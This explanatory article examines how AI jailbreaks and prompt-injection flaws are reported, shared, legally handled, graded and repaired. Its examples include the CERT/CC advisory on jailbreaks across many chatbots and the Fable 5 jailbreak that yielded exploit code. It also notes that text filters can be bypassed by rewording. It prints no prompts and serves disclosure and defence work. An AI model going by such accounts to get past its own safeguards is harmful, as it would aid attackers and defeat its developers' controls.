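To reduce the repetition, Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that lets a reporter write one report and choose who receives it. Between June and August 2025 they discussed the design with 49 experts from 32 organisations, including staff of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. The security researchers among them used early versions to report real flaws they had already found.

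The experts disagreed about how long the form should be. Those who report flaws wanted a short form and warned that a long one would put others off, while those who receive reports wanted enough detail to sort the reports and reproduce the flaws. The designers compromised by making six fields compulsory and allowing up to 30, with most of the optional ones hidden unless earlier answers make them relevant.

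FLARE-AI opens with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the reporter answers yes to the last question, the tool does not accept the report and directs her to the appropriate authorities. The other two answers determine the type of report. The student's jailbreak has not yet harmed anyone but could help an attacker, so she would file a vulnerability report, which includes questions about malicious use that a report of an accidental fault does not.

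She then names the affected models, describes the flaw and adds any evidence she has. The tool shows her the usage policies that the flaw may violate and suggests recipients, such as the developers of the models she named, CERT/CC and the incident databases. It produces a file with labelled fields that other software can read, and can convert it to formats that some recipients already use. She can download the file and send it herself, or have the tool send it to the recipients she selects. By default the tool keeps no copy on its server.

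Flaws that affect several models caused difficulties even in this design. Academics who tried it were unsure whether to select every affected model or state that the flaw was widespread. Security researchers expected many near-duplicate reports, because two people can report the same jailbreak with slightly different prompts. They suggested using software that compares the meaning of reports rather than their wording. Google had cited the same difficulty as a reason for keeping jailbreaks out of its bounty programme.

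The public version is still a demonstration. When Zhu and colleagues announced it in July 2026, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly from it. For the rest, the tool prepares a list of recipients and a file, which the reporter has to send.

Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. The designers clarified confusing terms and added missing options after early trials, but Longpre and colleagues leave its effect on reporting rates, triage and coordination to future research. It will very likely save reporters time once delivery works, but it may not speed up repairs, because staff can ignore an automatic delivery as easily as an email.

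Reports sent through a coordinator may do better. FLARE-AI can pass a report to VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to manage disclosures among several vendors. According to Carnegie Mellon University, specialists at the Software Engineering Institute then review the report and, if they think it is warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected developers and with companies that build on their models. They can also issue a public notice. If the specialists took up her case, the student would have one correspondent instead of four.

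### A jailbreak advisory from CERT/CC

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) had coordinated such a case a year before FLARE-AI appeared. Its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025, VU#667211) describes two jailbreaks that worked with almost identical wording on the products of many companies. David Kuzsmar reported one that affected ChatGPT, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and the models of the French company Mistral. Jacob Liddle reported the other, which affected all of these except Meta AI. Both could get the services to produce content about weapons, controlled substances, phishing and malicious software. CERT/CC considered the jailbreaks low in severity on their own, but thought the number of affected services made an attack more likely.

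According to the note, CERT/CC contacted Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X, which it lists as Grok's vendor, on 8 April. CERT/CC published on 25 April, so the first group had 50 days to respond, Meta had 38 and X had 17. Because a shared publication date gives the last company contacted the least time, the student has good reason to write to her four companies on the same day. The note doesn't list Microsoft as a vendor, although it names Copilot as affected by both jailbreaks.

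Only DeepSeek sent CERT/CC a statement. It said that the reported problem was a traditional jailbreak rather than a vulnerability in the system's architecture, and that the model had made up the apparent internal settings in the example. The vendor table therefore lists DeepSeek as "not affected" by Kuzsmar's jailbreak, even though the main text includes it among the affected services. The table lists the other six vendors' status as unknown.

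This makes the note's account of the repair hard to accept as written. According to the note, various vendors provided statements and altered their services to prevent the jailbreak, but it doesn't name any that did so or describe any of the changes. Some companies may have acted and told CERT/CC informally, but a Gemini or Claude user could not have learned from the note whether that product was now safer.

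An advisory about ordinary software can avoid this vagueness by naming the fixed version for customers to install. A chatbot company can change its service without issuing a new version number, and the change may only make a jailbreak work less often. To be useful, an advisory about a jailbreak would need test results, such as the share of attempts that succeeded before and after the change, but the note has none.

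CERT/CC sent the reports to seven vendors, including some that exclude jailbreaks from their bounty programmes, but it could not make the vendors answer. It publicly credited the two finders.

### Other intermediaries

Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, runs 0DIN, a bug bounty and coordinated disclosure programme for AI systems. It accepts reports about any company's systems and acts as go-between for the reporter and the affected vendors. Its form has only ten fields, but nine are compulsory and reporters cannot stay anonymous. Someone who finds a flaw in several products can deal with one organisation for both the report and the reward. But like CERT/CC, 0DIN depends on each vendor to fix the flaw.

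AI companies also share information about flaws with each other through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a March 2025 agreement that allows members to share information about flaws (explicitly including jailbreaks), threats to their models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Before the agreement, the Forum had arranged for researchers at other member companies to hear about several jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing.

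Under the agreement, a company may use a jailbreak shared by another only for safety and security purposes, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The recipient can use it to improve its safeguards, test its models or generate training data that closes a known safety gap. The Forum also set up legal and technical arrangements to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law, which address some of the reasons a company might keep a jailbreak from its rivals.

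Members have used the agreement to exchange whole collections of jailbreaks, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. The Forum's 2026 brief says the exchange led to "concrete safety and security improvements". Neither document says how many flaws the companies shared, how soon they shared them or what they changed as a result. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who want companies to rely on this channel much more, have asked for figures on its use.

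If the student reported her jailbreak to OpenAI, OpenAI could share it with Google and Anthropic under the agreement, but it would not have to. SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, is not a member, so it would not learn of the jailbreak unless she reported it to the company herself. Outsiders cannot submit flaws to the Forum under the agreement. The Forum plans a trial with AI companies outside its membership and is exploring how to share information with governments.

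The Frontier Model Forum defends the narrow membership by arguing that companies share candidly only if they trust the recipients and do not expect penalties or a loss of competitive advantage, and that a wider exchange could overwhelm everyone with reports of little value. These are reasonable grounds for limiting who reads the details of a dangerous jailbreak, but they do not explain why an outsider who finds one could not submit it to the members.

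Government institutes can also find shared flaws. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test companies' models with access that ordinary users lack. An institute that works with several developers can try a method that defeats one model on the others. A company's own testers don't have that access to other companies' models. Some governments hire outside testers instead. Gleave's non-profit, FAR.AI, tests released models for clients that include the European Union's AI Office.

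Government review may become more regular in the United States. An executive order of June 2026 requires a system through which AI companies submit advanced models for federal review up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them, according to *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026). An outsider who finds a flaw after release still has to report it to the companies or to a coordinator.

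### The proposal for a clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that one independent organisation should handle jailbreaks for the whole industry. It would accept reports all year from users and researchers whose identity it had verified, and grade the reports on a common scale with help from outside specialists. It would then notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a time-limited embargo. After the embargo, it would help the finder publish, pay a reward from a fund the companies pay into, and release statistics on how many jailbreaks each model had and how long they took to fix.

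The idea builds on Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), which proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center to send standard reports to everyone affected. The 2026 version adds grading, rewards and statistics. The statistics might matter most, because they would put public pressure on a company that ignored reports. For VU#667211, a table of repair times would have shown which vendors had fixed the jailbreaks and which had not.

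The US government already runs a clearinghouse for the growing number of software vulnerabilities that people find with the help of AI. The White House launched it, under the name Gold Eagle, in July 2026. It checks incoming reports, removes duplicates and opens cases on the VINCE platform for those that qualify, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. A vulnerability that Claude finds in a bank's software would belong in Gold Eagle, but a jailbreak of Claude might not qualify. Both could still end up in VINCE, because FLARE-AI also sends reports there.

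When the Gold Eagle clearinghouse launched, SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that the government had not said which agency would run it from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. The article also reported that Gold Eagle would coordinate repairs rather than order them. In Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, lawyers advise companies to consider how liability and confidentiality will work before taking part.

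Data protection would be an even greater concern for a clearinghouse that held jailbreaks. Longpre and colleagues warn that a central collection of flaws could attract attackers looking for unfixed ones. They reduce this danger in FLARE-AI by not storing reports centrally. A clearinghouse would have to store them, because its staff would need the prompt and the harmful answers to grade a jailbreak and would have to keep the case open until every company had responded.

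The number of unfixed jailbreaks the clearinghouse held would depend on how fast companies fixed them. If ten serious jailbreaks arrived each month and each took three months to fix, it would hold about thirty unfixed ones at any time. Jailbreaks recorded as fixed would remain dangerous too, since a fix rarely stops a jailbreak completely and the same jailbreak may work much better on another company's model.

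Separate reports can also leak. The student's four messages would put copies of the same attack in four companies' systems, and any one copy could help an attacker against all four models. If each company independently has a 2% chance of leaking its copy during the embargo, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98^4, or about 7.8%. Adding a clearinghouse with the same 2% risk would raise it to about 9.6%, a small difference for a single jailbreak. The greater danger is that one break-in at the clearinghouse would expose every open case at once.

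Reporting flaws without a clearinghouse is often worse than using one. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* describes people either emailing a flaw quietly to one developer and never hearing of it again, or posting it on social media, where attackers can read it immediately. If even some of the people who now post jailbreaks submitted them privately to a clearinghouse instead, fewer working attacks could circulate, despite the added risk of a leak.

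The clearinghouse could avoid much of the danger by limiting what it stores, because its proposed functions need different amounts of storage. It needs only to receive a report and forward it to notify companies. Staff grading a report need the harmful answers during the assessment, but could then delete them and keep only the score. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suggest that the clearinghouse host shared data for training safety classifiers, which would mean keeping many examples of successful attacks indefinitely. Six large developers already exchange such material through the Frontier Model Forum. A new clearinghouse could leave the training data there and start with notification and grading, although SpaceXAI and other non-members would then need another source of examples.

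Identity checks would help keep out people who want to misuse the system, but they would also exclude anyone who will only report anonymously. Companies might object to the plan to notify governments. The Frontier Model Forum warns that firms will share less if joining an exchange exposes them to regulatory reporting duties. That concern applies less here because the reports would come from outsiders, so a company could not withhold them. A company could still refuse to pay into the reward fund or disclose when it fixed a flaw. Without repair dates, the clearinghouse would have to retest each model itself to produce its statistics.

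## The legal terms of testing, reporting and publishing

To find her jailbreak, the doctoral student had to break the rules of every company whose model she tested. A company's usage policy lists what people may not do with its models. The terms of service make that policy binding, so the company can close the account of anyone who breaks it or take them to court. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited much of the research that exposes flaws, including jailbreaking. The companies wrote these terms to deter abuse, but did not make clear when someone could provoke a harmful answer to study it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August 2026 that such testing still violates developers' usage policies.

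### Account bans

A researcher is probably more likely to lose her account than to be sued. Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, the chatbot company Inflection and the image-generation company Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, but they withheld most of the details to keep the researchers anonymous. In the case they describe, an artist investigated what he called Midjourney's "visual plagiarism problem", and the company repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Suspensions without refunds can cost hundreds of dollars, and if a company also blocklists a researcher's credit card and email address, she will struggle to open another account.

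If OpenAI closed the student's account over the weapons jailbreak, she would lose money and could no longer study prompt injection in ChatGPT.

Enforcement varies, and Longpre and colleagues describe OpenAI's as often lax. Many people therefore test ChatGPT without trouble, but they cannot know in advance what will get them banned. As a result, some choose safer tests, such as mild prompts instead of dangerous ones. Others work on Meta's Llama models, which they can download and run on their own computers without an account that could be suspended. But testing a downloaded model reveals nothing about the classifiers and account monitoring that protect a commercial chatbot.

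These observations come from informal discussions among the paper's authors and their colleagues. They show that companies have suspended researchers, but not how often, and they leave out researchers who gave up before starting.

### Hacking law and copyright law

Two American laws could support a lawsuit against the student. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows civil claims against people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. Longpre and colleagues think an AI developer could use it against someone who accesses a model in an unintended way, although they say the legal analysis is complicated for attacks on models. They also note that when OpenAI tried to have the New York Times's lawsuit dismissed, it alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

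Violating the Act can also be a crime. In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced a policy against charging people for good-faith security research, which it defines as testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw while avoiding harm to the public. The student's email that steals private messages clearly fits this definition. A jailbreak that makes a chatbot write racist text may not, because it is unclear whether that is a security flaw. The policy does not stop a company from suing.

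The other law is section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids people to circumvent technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office, recommends exemptions to the Librarian of Congress. In the round that ended in 2024, researchers asked for an exemption to study biased, sexually explicit or copyright-infringing output from generative AI. They argued that section 1201 discouraged this work by forbidding them to bypass safeguards such as account authentication.

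Opponents replied that the exemption was broad enough to cover Blu-ray players and that the technology was too new for such a rule (U.S. Copyright Office, 2024). The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a government agency that advises on these exemptions, supported the researchers. It proposed adapting the existing exemption for security research by dropping the requirement that researchers work on a lawfully acquired device or with the operator's permission. Someone testing ChatGPT on OpenAI's servers would find that requirement hard to meet.

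The Register recommended against the exemption. She accepted that the research was important but found that the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control over their own platforms. If OpenAI closes the student's account, a copyright exemption does not oblige the company to reopen it. Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office said the decision was not a judgement on the policy behind the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201", according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

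This reasoning gave the researchers part of what they wanted. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the Office concluded that jailbreak prompts and prompt injections do not in themselves violate section 1201, and neither does opening a new account after a ban or getting round limits on how fast a user can send requests. NTIA had thought that some prompts might violate the section. The Center's post presents the outcome as a success for the Hacking Policy Council, which had asked for the clarification, but acknowledges that a researcher who breaks encryption to study bias may still be liable under section 1201 and that the decision gives no protection under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Opening a second account after a ban could still breach the company's terms.

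For the next round, the U.S. Copyright Office sorted the new petitions into ten classes on 28 October 2026, with comments due in stages between 7 December 2026 and 22 March 2027, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). It is unclear from the Office's overview whether AI research is among the ten. The Register intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except the one for medical device repair, so the exemption for security research will probably continue until October 2030. Even if researchers win an AI exemption this time, they will still depend on the companies for their accounts.

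### Safe harbours

A company can remove much of this risk by offering a safe harbour, a promise not to act against researchers who follow its rules. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) pointed out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that Congress encourages companies to protect security research this way, but that AI safety research had no equivalent.

Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two commitments, one about lawsuits and one about accounts. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue or threaten anyone who researches in good faith and follows its disclosure policy. It would treat the research as authorised under hacking law, make no claim under section 1201 and waive any of its own terms that forbid the work. Under the technical safe harbour, it would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, hear appeals openly and restore accounts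 it had closed by mistake. The student needs both, because a company that has promised not to sue her can still suspend her account.

In return, the researcher would have to test only the systems in scope, report her findings promptly, keep away from other people's data and hold back the details for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Within those limits she could investigate any behaviour that the usage policy prohibits, so hate speech would be covered as well as stolen data.

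Criminals might claim to be researchers to get the protection. Longpre and colleagues answer that it would depend on what a person did, which a court can examine afterwards. Someone who sold a jailbreak instead of reporting it would have no defence. This argument is convincing for lawsuits but less so for decisions about accounts, because a company that receives a stream of requests about pathogens has to decide quickly whether to block them, and a researcher and a criminal may be sending the same messages.

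The paper offers two ways to deal with this. A university or another trusted body could vet researchers in advance, give them access keys and take responsibility for any misuse. Or the company could keep suspending accounts but offer a transparent appeal, ideally with an independent reviewer. With a university key, the student could work without interruption, but a university responsible for misuse would have a reason to turn down risky projects. Researchers without such backing could still appeal, but they would have no access while they waited.

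Longpre and colleagues also insisted that a company should not be the only judge of whether research was done in good faith. In early 2024, Anthropic and Meta reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide this, which would have let them withdraw protection from research they disliked.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, the 2025 paper which proposed the Disclosure Coordination Center, made safe harbours part of a larger plan. It called for standard flaw reports with agreed rules for testers, company disclosure programmes that accept all kinds of flaws and protect people who report them, and shared infrastructure to distribute the reports. Researchers have since built a version of the standard report and the distribution system in FLARE-AI, but only companies and lawmakers can grant researchers legal protection.

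### What companies have promised

Before the 2024 proposal was published, OpenAI saw an early draft and extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although Longpre and colleagues found it unclear which activities these phrases covered. Other developers' safe harbours were limited to conventional security problems, such as unauthorised access to accounts.

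The legal position of jailbreak researchers was still uncertain in 2026. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that safe harbours may not clearly apply to them, because companies often exclude jailbreaks from the security programmes that the safe harbours cover. Google's AI bounty excludes jailbreaks, as do the public security bounties of OpenAI and Anthropic. The student's legal position is more secure if Anthropic accepts her into its private biology programme, where the company authorises the testing and supplies the access.

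Anthropic receives reports for that programme on the platform HackerOne. In January, HackerOne (2026) announced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise for AI research that any of its client companies can adopt. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* covers tests of a model's behaviour, including attempts to bypass its safeguards. HackerOne names *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* among the recommendations it follows. Under its terms, a company should not decide alone whether research was in good faith, which directly addresses the complaint about "sole discretion". If the company and the researcher disagree, they should look to common practice in the field. The company may not withdraw the protection retroactively.

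However, each company has to opt in to the new AI safe harbour, whereas HackerOne turns on its older one, for conventional security research, by default in new programmes. Adopting the AI version does not change a programme's scope, so a company could display HackerOne's safe harbour badge while leaving its chatbot out of the programme. HackerOne also describes the protection in terms of legal action, so it would not by itself prevent an automated monitor from suspending the student's account.

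A researcher can look for the badge on Anthropic's programme pages, but she would still have to check the terms of OpenAI, which runs its public security bounty on Bugcrowd, and of Google, which takes reports on its own site. No company can protect her from every criminal charge. Longpre and colleagues point out that in some places it can be illegal to ask a model for certain content, particularly images, even for research.

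### Non-disclosure agreements

The private biology programmes offer the student clearer terms for testing, but she has to accept much tighter limits on what she may say. Under OpenAI's terms for the GPT-5.5 programme, "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA". "Completions" are the model's answers. The non-disclosure agreement therefore covers the student's own conclusions and OpenAI's replies as well as the dangerous text. If OpenAI rejected her jailbreak for a reason she thought was wrong, she probably could not publish the exchange.

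According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside its programme without express consent. They describe the restrictions at both companies as indefinite. In traditional coordinated disclosure, by contrast, researchers accepted an embargo of a few months and could still privately warn others who were affected.

Suppose the student submits her jailbreak to OpenAI and finds a week later that it also works on Gemini. To warn Google usefully, she would have to send the prompt or describe the method, and OpenAI could argue that both are "findings" under its agreement. She could reply that she obtained the Gemini result on Google's product, outside OpenAI's programme. The published terms contain nothing about other developers, so they do not settle the question. Under Anthropic's terms she could at least ask for consent, but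 Anthropic would then decide whether and when its competitor learned of the jailbreak. She would face the same uncertainty if she wanted to tell a government agency.

The companies have a strong case for some secrecy. A working jailbreak that gets a chatbot to give instructions for a biological weapon could help anyone who reads it, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that publishing one before the company has fixed it could cause serious harm. Even the restriction on resolved jailbreaks has some merit, since the same prompt may still work on another company's model. But that danger is also the best reason to let the student warn the other company, so that it can fix the flaw.

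Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose narrowing the agreements to cover full prompts and harmful outputs. Researchers could describe their work in general terms once the company had fixed the flaw or a reasonable disclosure period had passed. They could also notify governments and any other developer whose model was affected. Without the time limit, a company that never fixed the flaw could keep the researcher silent permanently.

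Deciding what counts as "general terms" would still be hard. If a jailbreak relies on one simple trick, an expert may be able to rebuild it from a one-sentence description. The company and the researcher would need to agree on the wording case by case. Someone other than the company would probably have to settle disputes, because the company could otherwise delay publication past the time limit by rejecting the wording.

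Anthropic already accepts similar terms for jailbreaks related to cyberattacks. Researchers who report one through its open programme for Claude Fable 5 can publish after coordinating the timing with the company, and the terms explicitly allow them to tell other affected vendors. Researchers who find a biology jailbreak have at least as much reason to warn other developers, such as Google.

Broad agreements may also drive away skilled testers. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". When OpenAI announced the GPT-5.5 programme, commenters on the technology forum Hacker News complained that participants would have no recourse if the company rejected their submissions. One commenter who worked on related subjects said signing was a lot to ask. Forum comments are weak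 evidence of how many good testers stay away, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that many jailbreakers publish on X instead.

### What to leave out of a paper

Researchers who stay outside the private programmes can decide what to publish. Longpre and colleagues found that researchers disagreed on whether to warn companies before publication, how long to wait, and whether to release their prompts. Some shared sensitive results only with close contacts, which kept the details away from attackers but also from other scientists who might have checked them.

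Academic conferences set some expectations. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, has told authors that warning a vendor 45 to 90 days before publication is consistent with their ethical obligations. It has also asked them to explain in their submissions how they are handling any vulnerability they found. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has authors complete a checklist that includes a question about safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. A set waiting period suits jailbreaks fairly well, because nobody has to decide when one counts as fixed, but researchers must still decide how much of the attack to print.

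She could publish the number of jailbreaks she found, or how often they worked, without printing prompts that readers could copy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave similarly report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models, and that these combined simple, publicly available techniques. Readers learn that the problem is common, but because the article does not name the two models or give the prompts, they cannot check the count or avoid the weaker products.

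Withholding details also makes it harder to study a defence. Researchers at another university cannot test whether their classifier stops a jailbreak without the prompts it uses. An author can share the prompts privately with researchers she trusts, but this favours people she already knows, and each copy she shares could leak.

### Google's automatic publication rule

Under the policy in *Expanding Transparency*, Google will automatically publish reports submitted to the Google & Alphabet Vulnerability Reward Program on or after 1 December 2026 if they earn $10,000 or more. It will wait at least 30 days after fixing the flaw and at least seven days after issuing the reward and notifying the researcher. Reports from special events or grants that may involve unreleased products are exempt.

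Researchers can remain anonymous and propose edits before publication, and Google will make its own edits to protect privacy. The company says the published reports will help human researchers and AI agents learn to find bugs. It also wants other bounty programmes to adopt a similar policy for all the reports they reward. By contrast, OpenAI's and Anthropic's biology programmes require researchers to stay silent even after receiving a reward.

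It is unclear whether the rule applies to flaws in Gemini. In its announcement, Google named the Google & Alphabet programme and noted that the separate Chrome and ChromeOS programmes already publish their reports, but did not mention the AI Vulnerability Reward Program. Google gave that programme its own name and reward table in 2025, which suggests the new rule may not automatically cover it.

If it does, Google will publish few AI reports, because only its two best-paid categories of attack can earn $10,000. The student's email that steals private messages falls into one of them, but her weapons jailbreak does not. Publishing the email report would be riskier than publishing a report of an ordinary bug, because if Google's fix blocked most but not all versions of the attack, attackers could use the hidden instructions as a starting point for versions that still work. Google allows for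 edits to "potentially sensitive content", so the student could ask it to remove the exact wording of the instructions and publish the rest.

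## How a company turns a report into a fix

When Google receives the student's report about the email that steals private messages, someone there has to confirm that the attack works, decide how serious it is and choose a repair. Engineers then check what else the repair affects and release it, and someone replies to her. Outsiders rarely see these steps. The Fable 5 jailbreak of June 2026 is an exception, because the US government restricted the model over it and Anthropic later published a timeline.

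### Receipt

AI has made reports much easier to write, but not to check. Google now gets 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, and the average report is three times as long, because people use AI agents both to find vulnerabilities and to write them up. If duplicates have lengthened at the same rate as reports overall, Google's staff have about 45 times as much duplicate text to deal with as in 2023. They have to read a report before they can tell it is a duplicate.

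On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its reward programme for open-source software, which covers projects such as the programming language Go. Google blamed automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". According to *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026), the reports had swamped Google's engineers and the projects' maintainers. Google will still deal with reports received before the freeze and has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. In the meantime, it directs researchers to its other programmes, including one that pays for security improvements to its open-source code.

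The freeze does not cover Google's AI programme, so the student can still submit her email attack. But a public channel for jailbreaks would probably attract the same flood of reports. Invalid ones would take longer to dismiss than false reports of software bugs, because one failed attempt does not disprove a jailbreak. This is a better argument for excluding jailbreaks than some that Google has given. A company could also manage the problem by requiring strong evidence, as OpenAI does with its 50% rule for prompt injections.

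Anthropic is setting up a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Someone still has to get each report to the right specialists. Barton-Cooper and Gleave had to approach people they knew on the relevant teams before a company paid attention to their findings. A student who has no such contacts will need them more as companies receive more machine-written reports.

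### Reproduction

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government placed export controls on it after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past its safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic reviewed their evidence and gave the same tasks to other models. It found that many weaker models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration code.

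These tests examined how much the jailbreak would help an attacker, whereas an analyst usually starts by checking whether it works. It did work, in that Fable 5 did something its safeguards should have blocked. But Anthropic concluded that it had unlocked only routine defensive work, which the safeguards blocked as a precaution. An analyst who tested only Fable 5 could have confirmed the jailbreak without learning how useful it would be to an attacker.

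### Severity grading

Companies had no common way to express that difference. Anthropic therefore began drafting the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Anthropic's strongest cybersecurity model for defensive work. Anthropic published the details of the draft in early July (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

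The framework has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A grader finds the level by scoring the jailbreak on four axes and adding up the scores.

| Axis | What earns a low score | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts |
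| Breadth | The jailbreak works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | The attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain matters most, because a jailbreak that scores zero on it is rated CJS-0 overall. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain score. If a jailbroken model lists fifty supposed vulnerabilities and only two are real, the attacker needs an expert to identify those two, and an attacker who has an expert needs the model less.

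Adding up the scores can understate some dangers. A jailbreak that is narrow, difficult to use and secret would score low on three of the axes even if it uncovered a critical flaw in software that millions of people use. The grader may therefore raise the final level above the calculated one, but may not lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it: an output severe enough by itself, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a jailbreak that becomes more dangerous when combined with others that have not yet been fixed.

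Grades also change over time. The Log4Shell jailbreak scores zero today, but Anthropic assumes that no other tool could find the vulnerability in December 2021, so the same model behavior would have received a higher grade then.

Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools makes sense for estimating how much danger it adds. But if a jailbreak gets the same help from Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, each company can point to the other two and give it a low grade, and none of them has an urgent reason to fix it.

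A jailbreak's grade depends partly on how easily others could discover it, so a researcher who keeps hers secret, as the company wants, helps keep its grade low. Publishing it raises the grade and may speed up the repair, but also gives attackers the method. A firm repair deadline for each grade would reduce the temptation to publish. So far Anthropic has made a commitment on timing only for the most severe class of jailbreak, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple a power grid. In those cases, it will start deploying temporary measures as soon as it confirms the severity.

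Software companies rate flaws on a common scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which Anthropic cites as an example of what AI lacks. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that designers of a jailbreak scale can learn from two decades of scoring software flaws. For now, the draft jailbreak scale covers only cyberattacks, so the student's biological-weapons jailbreak would still go to graders who use private rubrics.

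### The company as its own judge

Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that the company grading a jailbreak's severity has a reason to grade it low. Developers like to announce that their models withstood outside testing, and a confirmed universal jailbreak undermines that claim. Rubrics also differ, so a finding that one company treats as an emergency may hardly interest another. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers before release, but he says they still dispute the severity of its findings and decide alone when to update their safeguards.

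Soon after Anthropic launched Fable 5, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model. Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. At the end of June, Anthropic classed every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by then as minor. It may well have been right, but it did not name the vulnerabilities from the Amazon report or print the prompts in its post, so readers could not repeat the comparison with weaker models.

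The draft framework only partly meets the objection. An expert can now see which considerations count, and Anthropic's graders may not reduce a calculated level. But the graders also choose the four scores used to calculate it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want researchers to be able to appeal to an independent expert. If the company overruled the expert, its leadership would have to approve the decision and include it in published statistics, so that habitually rating jailbreaks too low would damage the company's reputation.

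The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) recommends that the US government run a central process for receiving reports of jailbreaks, assessing their severity and deciding on a response. It also recommends that CAISI and the National Security Agency meet model providers every month to review whether attackers or defenders are ahead.

A government has no chatbot to protect, so it has less reason to play down a jailbreak, but it can overreact to one. If Anthropic's tests were sound, the export controls took Fable 5 away from all its users because of a jailbreak that gave attackers only what they could already get from a weaker model. Officials will be blamed more for missing a dangerous jailbreak than for overreacting to a harmless one, so an independent grader would need technical staff who could test for themselves whether a jailbreak gives attackers more than weaker models do.

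### Choice of repair

The quickest fix is to block the reported text. An engineer adds it, or a pattern that matches it, to a filter that checks every message. The filter rarely blocks ordinary users' messages if the text is unusual, but an attacker can often get past it by rewording the prompt.

Retraining a safety classifier takes longer. Engineers collect examples of the attack, generate similar ones, add harmless messages and train the classifier to tell the attacks from the harmless messages. It can then recognise attacks that share no exact wording with the reported one. Anthropic chose this fix for the Amazon jailbreak.

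A company can also retrain the chatbot's main model to refuse the request. This could give the widest protection, but it can also change the model's answers on any other subject. The company therefore has to test the model again before release, and may prefer to save the fix for the next version.

The last option is to remove or restrict an interface feature that the attack depends on. This can stop the attack completely without changing the model. It doesn't stop jailbreaks that need only an ordinary text box, and customers who used the feature legitimately lose it.

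| Repair | Speed | Breadth | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
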